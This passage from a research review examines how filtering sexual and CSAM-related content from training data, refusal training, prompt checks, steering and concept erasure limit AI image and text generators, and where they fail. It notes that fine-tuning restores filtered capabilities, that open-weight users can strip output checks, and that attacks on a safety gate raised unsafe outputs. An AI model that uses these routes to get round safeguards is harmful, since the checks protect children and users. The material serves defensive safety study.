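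Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, keeping everything else the same. They tested a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. The glasses stood in for sexual content because they stayed in the training data and the model had to combine them with a child. Paid raters judged the generated images, and an image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses.

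The filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9. With prompts from an automatic search, the numbers fell to 9 and 7. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$, where $r$ is the success rate of a single attempt. Setting this to 95% for 12 attempts gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22.$$

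So more than one attempt in five worked, and the first success would take four or five attempts on average. Nine attempts correspond to a success rate of about 28%, and seven to about 35%. The unfiltered models needed only a few fewer attempts. This filter alone therefore did not raise the number of attempts needed to anywhere near the very large number that would protect a closed model.

Raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be six to eight years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. With the same prompts, the average age rose from about 7 to about 15. The figure of 12 attempts therefore understates how much the filter did to prevent images of young children. The filter had left pictures of young adults in the data, and the models may have been drawing on them.

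Filtering out images of children also affected how the models drew other subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures in a dataset of faces include a child. The filtered CC3M model, trained on a dataset where more than half of the pictures contain no people, did not have this problem. Neither model became worse at drawing women, but after filtering, the LAION-Face model more often drew women and mothers in the style of a painting. Both models drew mothers as older after filtering. A more selective filter solved two of these problems on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M.

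Creţu and colleagues question how well their stand-in, images of children wearing glasses, represents CSAM. Their images contain faces, many show no body, and everyone is dressed, whereas CSAM is more complex. A model that can put glasses on a child might therefore fail to produce CSAM, and nobody may lawfully test this. Their raters also disagreed at times about whether an image showed a child, which makes it hard even to define complete prevention. The experiment also filtered out only images of children and left in all the images of glasses. A developer who removed most adult content as well would presumably prevent more, but the experiment didn't measure how much more.

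Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022, is the best-known attempt to filter out pornography itself. According to the model card that Microsoft hosts for one version, the developers filtered the training data with LAION's explicitness classifier at a "conservative" threshold of 0.1. Fortune (2022) reported that the cleaner training data had made explicit images harder to generate. But Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which models from this series still produced sexually explicit content.

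Researchers don't yet agree on whether outputs depend on the number of pictures a filter misses or on their share of the dataset. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to be worse, since the same filter leaves more pictures behind. Their results don't separate the two explanations, because the filtered LAION-Face had both more pictures of children than CC3M and a higher share of them. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of one million and a dataset of eight million, and training on the smaller one led to more unsafe outputs, 26.2% against 20.6%. When they kept the share at 1.2%, the results for the two sizes were almost the same.

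This is probably because, when the number of training steps is fixed, the number of unsafe images a model is trained on depends on their share of the dataset. If this holds for billions of images, a filter that catches 95% of unsafe images would work about as well on a huge dataset as on a small one, even though it would miss more of them. Friedrich and colleagues tested no dataset larger than about eight million images.

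### What later training does

Creţu and colleagues found in experiments that later fine-tuning undid nearly all of the protection from filtering, and could even add a concept absent from the original model's training data. They conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none.

Fine-tuning can also weaken this protection unintentionally. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had classified as safe. The unsafe rate of the model trained on the cleanest data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the model trained on the most contaminated data, but the gap between them shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The unsafe rate may have risen because fine-tuning made the generated pictures more realistic, which made unsafe ones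 easier to recognise.

The Decoder reported that users protested the loss of nudity in Stable Diffusion 2, including a moderator of an online community who compared the model to an artist's brush that should not refuse any subject. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that users could fine-tune the model on NSFW content themselves, and that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model that included both NSFW content and images of children. His second point is a good reason to filter, but the first weakens it. A user who adds explicit material to a model trained on images of children recreates the combination Mostaque objected to, although the company did not supply the explicit material.

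### Why filtering worked better for biology text

The strongest evidence that the effects of filtering can last through later training comes from language model research on a subject unrelated to sex. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the stricter version, they dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other, they used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents late in training. The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered one in other subjects but much worse on the filtered topic, where they scored no better than guessing on one of the two tests.

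O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. But they could still use the information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A filtered chatbot that searches the web could presumably use sexual text in the same way.

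Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found something similar for medicine. They removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' performance in related subjects such as biology. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, and a mediocre classifier could still work if the researchers lowered its threshold and trained for long enough.

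Filtering text for harmful content in general has worked less well. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models on different mixtures. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless mathematics data and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
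| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |
| Full method, including warning tags on unsafe text | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen harmful material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. The improvement came from the text they added. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so these figures don't show what would happen with sexual requests alone. O'Brien and colleagues later tested some of these models and found that the filtered ones were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

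O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain the difference. A scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents can't infer it. A tendency, such as rudeness or a readiness to help with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts and can develop from almost any text.

Sexual writing seems to depend more on a tendency than on particular facts. A model trained on romance novels and health leaflets already has most of the vocabulary, and it can learn storytelling from any fiction. An image model, however, has to learn what a naked body looks like. That is specific visual knowledge, which would explain why filtering reduced nudity so much in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment. But once a model has learned two things separately, it may need no further facts to combine them.

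The tests also differ in what counts as failure. Guessing on a four-option biology exam gives a score of 25%, so a model that scores 30% has learned almost nothing useful. But an image generator that produces the requested sexual image 22% of the time gives its user that image within a few minutes. If researchers judged both by the same standard, filtering would look less effective for biology and more effective for images.

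The two kinds of material also differ in how common they are. Dangerous biology is a rare specialist subject, so O'Brien and colleagues could remove far more text than necessary without harming the model's other abilities. Pictures of children made up 7% of one of Creţu and colleagues' datasets and 12% of the other, and they overlap with ordinary subjects such as families and schools. Biology is also harder to put back, because good specialist text is scarce and adult content is not. O'Brien and colleagues expect this scarcity to be a real obstacle, and the research materials they used for fine-tuning and testing came from a project that had cost more than $200,000.

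The effect of model size on image filtering is less clear. Creţu and colleagues expect more capable generators to combine concepts more easily, which would make filtering less effective, but Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their generator and saw almost no change. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale may apply only to knowledge that a model can't assemble from other things it has learned.

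### The case for imperfect filtering

Supporters of filtering can accept most of this and still recommend it, arguing that it makes misuse harder and accidental sexual output rarer, and that it respects the people in the removed pictures.

The argument about effort is strongest for closed models, where filtering works alongside other safeguards. Suppose a service blocks 99% of unwanted images. With an unfiltered model that produces such an image in 60% of attempts (an invented figure), a user would need about 500 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one. With a filtered model that does so in 22% of attempts, it would take about 1,360. The extra 860 attempts give the company more chances to notice the account and suspend it. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and Creţu and colleagues point out that determined offenders can spread their attempts over several accounts. Users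 of open models can remove the output check, which leaves only the effect of the filtering, and fine-tuning can undo that too.

There is less evidence that filtering prevents accidents, in which a harmless prompt produces an unsafe picture. Friedrich and colleagues also gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts, and about 1% of the results counted as unsafe whether the training data contained no unsafe pictures or nearly 10%. That is about their classifier's error rate. The comparison of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with F-Lite also found no advantage for "safe" training data. However, 1,000 prompts are far too few to detect a change from one accident in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Friedrich and colleagues also trained their models on AI-generated pictures with detailed captions. Filtering could well make more difference in a dataset like LAION-400M, where ordinary words for women often led to pornography.

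Respect for the people pictured is reason enough to remove CSAM and intimate pictures published without consent, whatever the effect on outputs. It is not a reason to remove pornography made by consenting adults or ordinary pictures of children, so it can't justify the broad filters needed to prevent a model from combining what it learns from the two.

Filtering may barely affect image quality if it removes little data. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality after removing 1.2% of their data. Nichol and colleagues removed much more, and their filtered model drew even an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than an unfiltered model of the same size. They suspect this was because it had fewer images to learn from.

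It is not yet known how clean a dataset has to be. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, cutting the unsafe share of the data from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe outputs by about one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered them by four. A weak filter may therefore achieve very little on a heavily contaminated dataset, and most of the benefit may come from the last and hardest part of the cleaning. Okawa and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes suggested that a model may learn nothing from unwanted examples if few enough remain, but none of the experiments with realistic pictures has found such a level for sexual content.

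A better test would be to train a large generator repeatedly, each time with fewer examples of a harmless stand-in, and count the attempts needed to produce the stand-in. Researchers should filter both halves of the combination, since a cautious developer could do the same. The main obstacle is cost. The first Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of hours of processor time on hundreds of specialised chips, and Creţu and colleagues could not afford even one training run of that size.

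## What filters remove by mistake, and the case for keeping some material

Every filter for sexual content also discards harmless material, mostly on a few subjects. A crude filter looks for features that are common in pornography and rare elsewhere, such as bare skin or words for parts of the body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name of an organ appears on 60% of pornographic pages and 0.5% of all other pages. A developer who removes every page with that word loses only one harmless page in 200, but the lost pages include nearly every page about cancer of that organ. A filter can therefore have a false positive rate of 0.5% overall and close to 100% for one subject.

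### What the C4 word list removed

The word list used to filter C4 was compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where blocking a harmless word does little damage. Using it to drop whole documents is a much bigger step. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had excluded and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. The list also targets slurs and swearing, so some of the remaining 69% may have been offensive in other ways.

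C4's blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed documents containing the words "lesbian" and "gay", researchers found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages were the kind the list was meant to catch, but many were ordinary. A model trained on C4 therefore learns from fewer pages about lesbians, though a smaller share of those pages is pornographic.

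The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have labelled some merely informal or profane pages as African American English, which would inflate the first figure. African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4. Based on the removal rates, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, so the list is not the main reason the dialect is so rare there.

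Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web text. They expect models trained on text filtered this way to work worse on text by and about minorities. This is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it.

### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets and found that developers had become less open about how they filter for harmful content. They found no mention of such a filter for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Outsiders can therefore test only published methods.

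They tested seven of these filters on samples from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Software found about 128,000 mentions of people per sample and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion data collection. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows women's share of the remaining mentions.

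| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| The C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| A list of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
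| Quality filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Dolma's classifier removed them three times as often, although it removed far less overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm makes women rarer in training data. They are right, but the effect is small. The C4 list lowered women's share of mentions by about 0.3 percentage points, and women were only about a fifth of the people mentioned before filtering.

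The quality filters removed much more text and raised women's share. Stranisci and Hardmeier give this increase little weight because those filters don't find harmful text. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept over 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged, which is a good reason not to use a quality filter as a safety measure. But most developers apply a quality filter anyway, and if the two kinds of filter remove text independently of each other, the filtered dataset has a slightly larger share of women than the raw crawl.

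Part of the gap between women and men also comes from filters working as intended. Among sentences about Western women, the harm filters most often removed those mentioning pornographic actors, although this occupation is not among the women's five most common in the samples. Some of the removed sentences were probably pornographic, while others may have come from news reports or biographies.

The test covers only people with a Wikidata entry. It doesn't cover forum posts by ordinary women or other text that women wrote, which filters might well treat differently.

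### Missing women in DALL-E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports a larger effect in pictures. The company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on unfiltered data and one on data without the pictures its classifiers had flagged as sexual or graphically violent. When the prompt was "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

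OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The filters had removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

OpenAI suggests two causes: the web shows women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may themselves be biased against pictures of women. The first could be enough. Suppose that 12% of the pictures of women in a dataset are explicit and 4% of the pictures of men, and that a filter with no bias at all catches 95% of explicit pictures and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It then removes

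$$0.12 \times 0.95 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 13\%$$

of the pictures of women and about 6% of the pictures of men. These percentages are invented, but they show that a gap like OpenAI's doesn't prove that the classifier was unfair.

However, the word "woman" became only about 9% rarer in the captions relative to "man", which is too small a change to fully explain why the generated executives went from mostly men to nearly all men. Perhaps the filters removed more images of women in some settings than in others, or the generator exaggerates small imbalances in its data.

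OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs now make up a third of the pictures. If each remaining dog counts twice, the balance returns to half and half. To do this without listing every affected subject by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each picture the weight

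$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

A picture that looks four times as typical of the unfiltered data as of the filtered data gets a weight of 4. The method works only if this classifier is fairly crude. A perfect one would learn which pictures the filter had removed and give all the remaining pictures the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier that could detect only broad categories.

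After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting also restores the original bias, so a corrected model should still draw more male executives than female ones. If the filter removes every photo of a subject, such as breastfeeding, reweighting can't bring it back because there are no examples left to give extra weight.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes loosening the previous version's broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and adding narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the bias against drawing women. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, so women were no longer underrepresented, although OpenAI had changed much else as well. An early version of the model sometimes produced suggestive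 pictures, especially of women, from harmless prompts, and OpenAI added further safeguards to catch them.

### Whether a model has to know what it refuses

Some researchers argue for keeping some of the material that filters are meant to remove, as well as the harmless pages and pictures they remove by mistake. A chatbot can't reliably refuse a sexual request, help a moderator or answer a question about sexual health if it can't recognise what the text is about.

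In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of filtering out toxic text, which overlaps with sexual text. The C4 documents that their classifier scored as highly toxic were 4.6 times as sexually explicit as the average. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on data filtered at different thresholds. Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing such text. The models also got worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects, by 2.7% on average when the filter had removed 39% of the data.

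Longpre and colleagues caution that the loss of data alone might explain the weaker answers, but a quality filter that removed 54% of the same dataset slightly improved the average. A better explanation may be that toxic text often comes from books and other long documents, which are also well written. When the researchers left books out of another dataset, the model generated less toxic text but answered questions less well.

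In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if developers then train or steer the model away from toxicity. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of C4 text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, from 0% to 25% of the data.

Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, and a model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues call this entanglement, and for concept $i$ with direction $v_i$ (a vector of length 1) they define it as

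$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If entanglement is close to 1, pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs another. In a tiny test model, entanglement was highest for patterns that were rare in the training data and fell as they became more common. Li and colleagues inferred that a model trained on very clean text would represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, making it hard to suppress without damaging them.

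The table compares a model trained on clean text with one trained on 10% forum posts, the share that worked best. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic. Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text.

| Method used after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
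| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on forum posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, but with every treatment it was less toxic. The improvement was small with ordinary fine-tuning and large with steering. Strong steering made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, almost doubling its perplexity, while weak steering raised perplexity by only about 3%. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to break their safeguards. With strong steering, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against the model trained on forum posts and 46% against the other, but with so few prompts the difference could be chance.

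All of these gains depend on steering, which happens after pretraining. Someone who downloads an open model can skip the steering and be left with the more toxic of the two models. For open-weight models, the same results are therefore an argument for filtering.

### Newer evidence on the same question

Two studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether to keep some harmful material in training data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and varied how long each one learned only from safe text. Under ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. The safest models switched from safe text, after 20% or 60% of the training, to a mixture that included harmful pages rewritten with warnings and examples of refusals.

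The study by Sam and colleagues only partly supports Li and colleagues. It suggests that a model benefits from learning about harmful material, but the successful models learned from rewritten pages and refusals, and none of the comparisons used raw forum posts. It also isn't independent of the earlier work on safety pretraining by Maini and colleagues, because the two teams overlap and the later study reused the earlier one's rewritten data.

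Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows almost nothing about. They removed medical tokens from the training data, then fine-tuned their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with the stricter token filter refused about twice as many health questions as an unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

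Their explanation also shows why toxicity may be different. Medical terms were nearly new to the filtered models, so the models only had to learn to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. Toxic sentences usually consist of familiar words, so a model has to judge how the words fit together. The filtered models were also poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could teach them to refuse all medical questions but probably not those about a single branch.

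Sexual content takes fine judgement because a general chatbot may have to decline to write an explicit scene but still answer a question about contraception, and the two share much of their vocabulary. A model with no sexual text in its training data might learn to refuse both, or might answer the contraception question incorrectly. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, the models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips.

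This makes a strong case for keeping sex education, medical pages and novels with sex scenes, but a much weaker one for keeping pornography in bulk. The experiments all used small language models, and none varied the amount of sexual text. 4chan posts are also mostly a source of abuse and prejudice. Moderation doesn't require a general-purpose model that knows pornography well, because a company can train a separate classifier on labelled examples and keep those examples out of the general-purpose model's training data.

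The case for keeping some material doesn't extend to CSAM, which is illegal and harms the child however useful the resulting model might be. Developers can also detect it without leaving it in a general model's training data. NCMEC, which is legally allowed to hold such material, can give a developer controlled access to train a separate classifier, as it did for the one OpenAI released in November 2026. Lawful writing about abuse, such as advice for victims or worried parents, is worth keeping because a chatbot needs it to respond sensibly when someone describes being abused. A word-list filter would probably delete much of it.

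### Whether image generators need nudes to draw bodies

The argument about refusals hardly applies to image generators, because a separate classifier usually does the blocking. Their users argue instead that a model trained without nudity draws human bodies badly, because image models, like art students, learn anatomy from nudes.

The claim that filtering out adult content makes models worse at drawing bodies became popular after Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had used a strict threshold to filter out such content. Two weeks later, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a version with a less aggressive filter and "improved anatomy and hands". The claim returned in June 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which produced badly distorted people, especially when they were lying on grass. Some users blamed the company's censorship, according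 to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024), while Techzine described the filter theory as online speculation. Stability AI admitted the release had fallen short. The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* mentions trouble with certain poses and with words that were rare in the training data.

This is weak evidence. Version 2.1 was version 2.0 with additional training, so it might have produced better hands even with the old filter. The claim of improvement also comes from the company selling the model. The distorted bodies of 2024 don't show what caused them either.

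If filtering was to blame for badly drawn people, the loss of pictures of clothed people is a likelier cause than the loss of nudes. Stability AI said that the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1 still removed adult content but mistakenly removed fewer harmless pictures. A strict filter could easily discard swimwear, athletes and anyone lying down, and a generator will draw a pose badly if it is rare in the data. A more accurate filter would solve that problem without adding any pornography.

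The closest measurements are of concept erasure, which removes nudity from a trained model rather than from its training data. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested whether erasure methods also damage a model's ability to draw other features of the body. The worst method did, apparently because it had taught the model to associate the whole human body with nudity. A model that never saw nudity would not learn that association, so the result doesn't apply to models trained on filtered data.

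Friedrich and colleagues found that light filtering left image quality intact, but an overall quality score could easily fail to reflect errors such as a sixth finger, so this doesn't settle whether training on nudes helps a generator draw bodies correctly. A proper test would train two generators on the same images of clothed people, adding nudes for only one, and have people count the errors in hands and limbs.

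## Blocking sexual outputs after training

Filtering the training data leaves gaps, so developers add safeguards to the trained model. An image service can use up to five of them. Software checks the prompt, a chatbot that handles the request may refuse it, and a steering method may change the picture while the model is generating it. The developer may also have altered the model's weights so that it can no longer draw certain things. Finally, the service checks the finished picture.

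### How researchers score the safeguards

The standard test set is I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 4,703 prompts in seven categories: sexual content, violence, self-harm, shocking content, hate, harassment and illegal activity. Researchers run prompts like these through a generator with and without a safeguard, then report the share of pictures that an automatic detector flags as unsafe. The detector for nudity is often NudeNet, whose dataset turned out to contain abuse images. Other detectors also cover violence and disturbing scenes.

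The detector's mistakes go straight into the score. If a share $q$ of the pictures is really unsafe, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the measured share is

$$m = qr + (1-q)f.$$

If a detector flags 2% of a generator's pictures, that could mean that 4% are unsafe and the detector finds half of them. It could also mean that none are unsafe and the detector wrongly flags one in 50. A safeguard can also change the detector's recall, which is the share of unsafe pictures it finds. If the safeguard makes the generator produce paintings instead of photographs, and the detector is worse at spotting nudity in paintings, the share of pictures flagged will fall by more than the share that are unsafe.

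### Checks on the prompt

The crudest prompt check is a blocklist of words. A more flexible one compares numerical summaries of prompts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe the usual rule, which blocks a prompt $p$ if it is too close to any prompt $p^*$ on a list $\mathcal{P}$ of unsafe ones:

$$\max_{p^* \in \mathcal{P}} \text{sim}\big(f(p), f(p^*)\big) > \tau.$$

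Here $f$ turns a prompt into numbers and $\tau$ is the threshold. The check usually takes far less computation than generating a picture, and a blocked request uses almost none. The drawback is that the check also blocks some harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety filters and nudity detectors had false positive rates as high as 99%. That must be an extreme case, since few people would use a service that blocked nearly every ordinary picture.

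Yang and colleagues tested seven prompt filters, three of them commercial, and found average accuracies between 53% and 65%. Guessing would score about 50% if half the prompts were harmless. All seven filters did better on prompts that attackers had disguised than on plain I2P prompts. The most likely reason is that many I2P prompts contain no explicit words but still tend to produce unsafe pictures, which a filter can't detect from the words alone.

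OpenAI's moderation service classified only 62% of the prompts correctly, but given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it would score the harmful one higher about 91% of the time. Its accuracy was therefore low mainly because the threshold didn't suit this task.

A prompt check is separate software, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Kale and colleagues say that content moderation is not feasible for open-source deployments.

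### Refusal training

Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a language model which requests to decline. Refusing takes no extra time, but a model trained to refuse too broadly also declines harmless requests.

Training a model to refuse also works only up to a point. When Maini and colleagues added examples of refusals to their training text, a quarter of harmful requests still succeeded. For child abuse material, Kale and colleagues write that the guidelines developers use in training may not reflect how offenders behave, and that no public benchmark exists to check. When a model's weights are public, the downloaded model still has its refusal training, but a user can remove it by fine-tuning.

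An ordinary diffusion model can't refuse a request, since it turns noise into a picture whatever the prompt. In many products, though, a chatbot takes the request first and can refuse to pass it to the image generator. What the chatbot refuses depends partly on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company can rewrite in minutes.

### Steering during generation

Steering changes the calculation that turns noise into a picture, without changing the model's weights. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a short learned vector, $v^*$, in front of the numbers that represent the prompt. To train the vector, the researchers had a language model rewrite 572 unsafe prompts into safe ones with a similar meaning. They then adjusted the vector until adding it to an unsafe prompt led the generator towards the picture for the safe version.

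Training balanced two goals, changing unsafe pictures and leaving harmless ones alone:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{harmless}}.$$

In a test on sexual prompts, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.8 cut the unsafe share from 66.5% to 1.0%. But the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 26.33 to 20.34, a large drop on this scale. Jing and colleagues added a gate to avoid damaging ordinary pictures. The gate is a small classifier that gives each prompt a risk score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The generator receives $\gamma v^*$, so a harmless prompt, which should have a $\gamma$ near 0, gets almost no steering.

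They compared the finished method with others on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Safeguard | Unsafe pictures from sexual prompts | Match with harmless prompts | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64% | 26.56 | 0.58 |
| Older steering method (SLD), strongest setting | 44.78% | 24.79 | 2.29 |
| Concept erasure (UCE) | 13.93% | 25.23 | 0.93 |
| Prompt scoring and correction (SafeGuider) | 11.44% | 26.27 | 6.25 |
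| Safety-tuned weights (SafeGen) | 2.49% | 24.64 | 3.27 |
| Learned vector without a gate (PromptGuard) | 1.99% | 25.75 | 0.59 |
| PromptSafe | 1.99% | 26.30 | 0.58 |

PromptSafe looks very good here because it matches the lowest unsafe rate, takes no measurable extra time and barely affects harmless pictures. The ranking at the bottom of the table is much less certain than it looks with two decimal places. Each percentage in the second column represents a whole number of pictures out of 201, so 1.99% is probably four pictures and 2.49% is five. With four failures in 201, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

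A bigger worry is that Jing and colleagues used the same published checker to choose their training prompts and to grade the results. Any kind of unsafe picture the checker misses could have entered the training set as "safe" and then passed the test.

The rate of unsafe pictures without protection also varies a lot between studies. Unprotected Stable Diffusion produced unsafe pictures for 73% of the sexual prompts here, while the 2025 study of SFW sampling found nudity in about 25% of pictures from prompts tagged "sexual". Different detectors and prompt selections could explain the gap. Jing and colleagues say their four categories come from I2P, but one of them, political content, isn't among I2P's seven. Unsafe rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the papers name the same test set.

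A related method checks for unsafe content while the picture is being generated and stops if it finds any. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. Liu and colleagues had found that unsafe content takes shape early, which supports checking at this stage. The classifier was right 92.45% of the time on average, and slightly more often on disguised prompts than on plain ones. Stopping at that step also saves most of the computation for that picture.

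The comparison with the seven prompt filters favors the new method, because its classifier had been trained on I2P prompts and the others were used ready-made. The harmless examples in its training data were also plain captions of photographs, so it may partly have learned to tell captions from the more elaborate prompts people write for image generators. And 92% is not very high for a busy service, which would block about one in 13 harmless requests if the classifier erred equally often on them.

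Zhang and colleagues propose editing only the part of the picture that looks harmful. An innocent user still gets a picture, and someone probing the filter no longer learns its limits from refusals. But users may receive an altered picture without knowing why.

All these methods are additions to the generator, so anyone with the weights can run it without them. Knowing a method in detail also helps an attacker get around it. When Jing and colleagues attacked their own gate, its accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99% to 70%, and the share of unsafe pictures rose from 6.25% to 11%.

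Most of this research uses small, old generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in 2022, three years before these two studies. Researchers use it because it is open and cheap to run, and because they can easily compare their results with those of earlier papers. Larger generators often use different text encoders, which can make these methods less effective. PromptSafe's vector, for example, worked less well when Jing and colleagues moved it to SDXL, a bigger model from the same family, without retraining it.

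### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes the model itself, so generating an image takes no extra step. (UCE's longer time in the table probably reflects differences in software.) The change also remains in downloaded copies, which makes erasure attractive for open-weight models. But people can often recover erased concepts.

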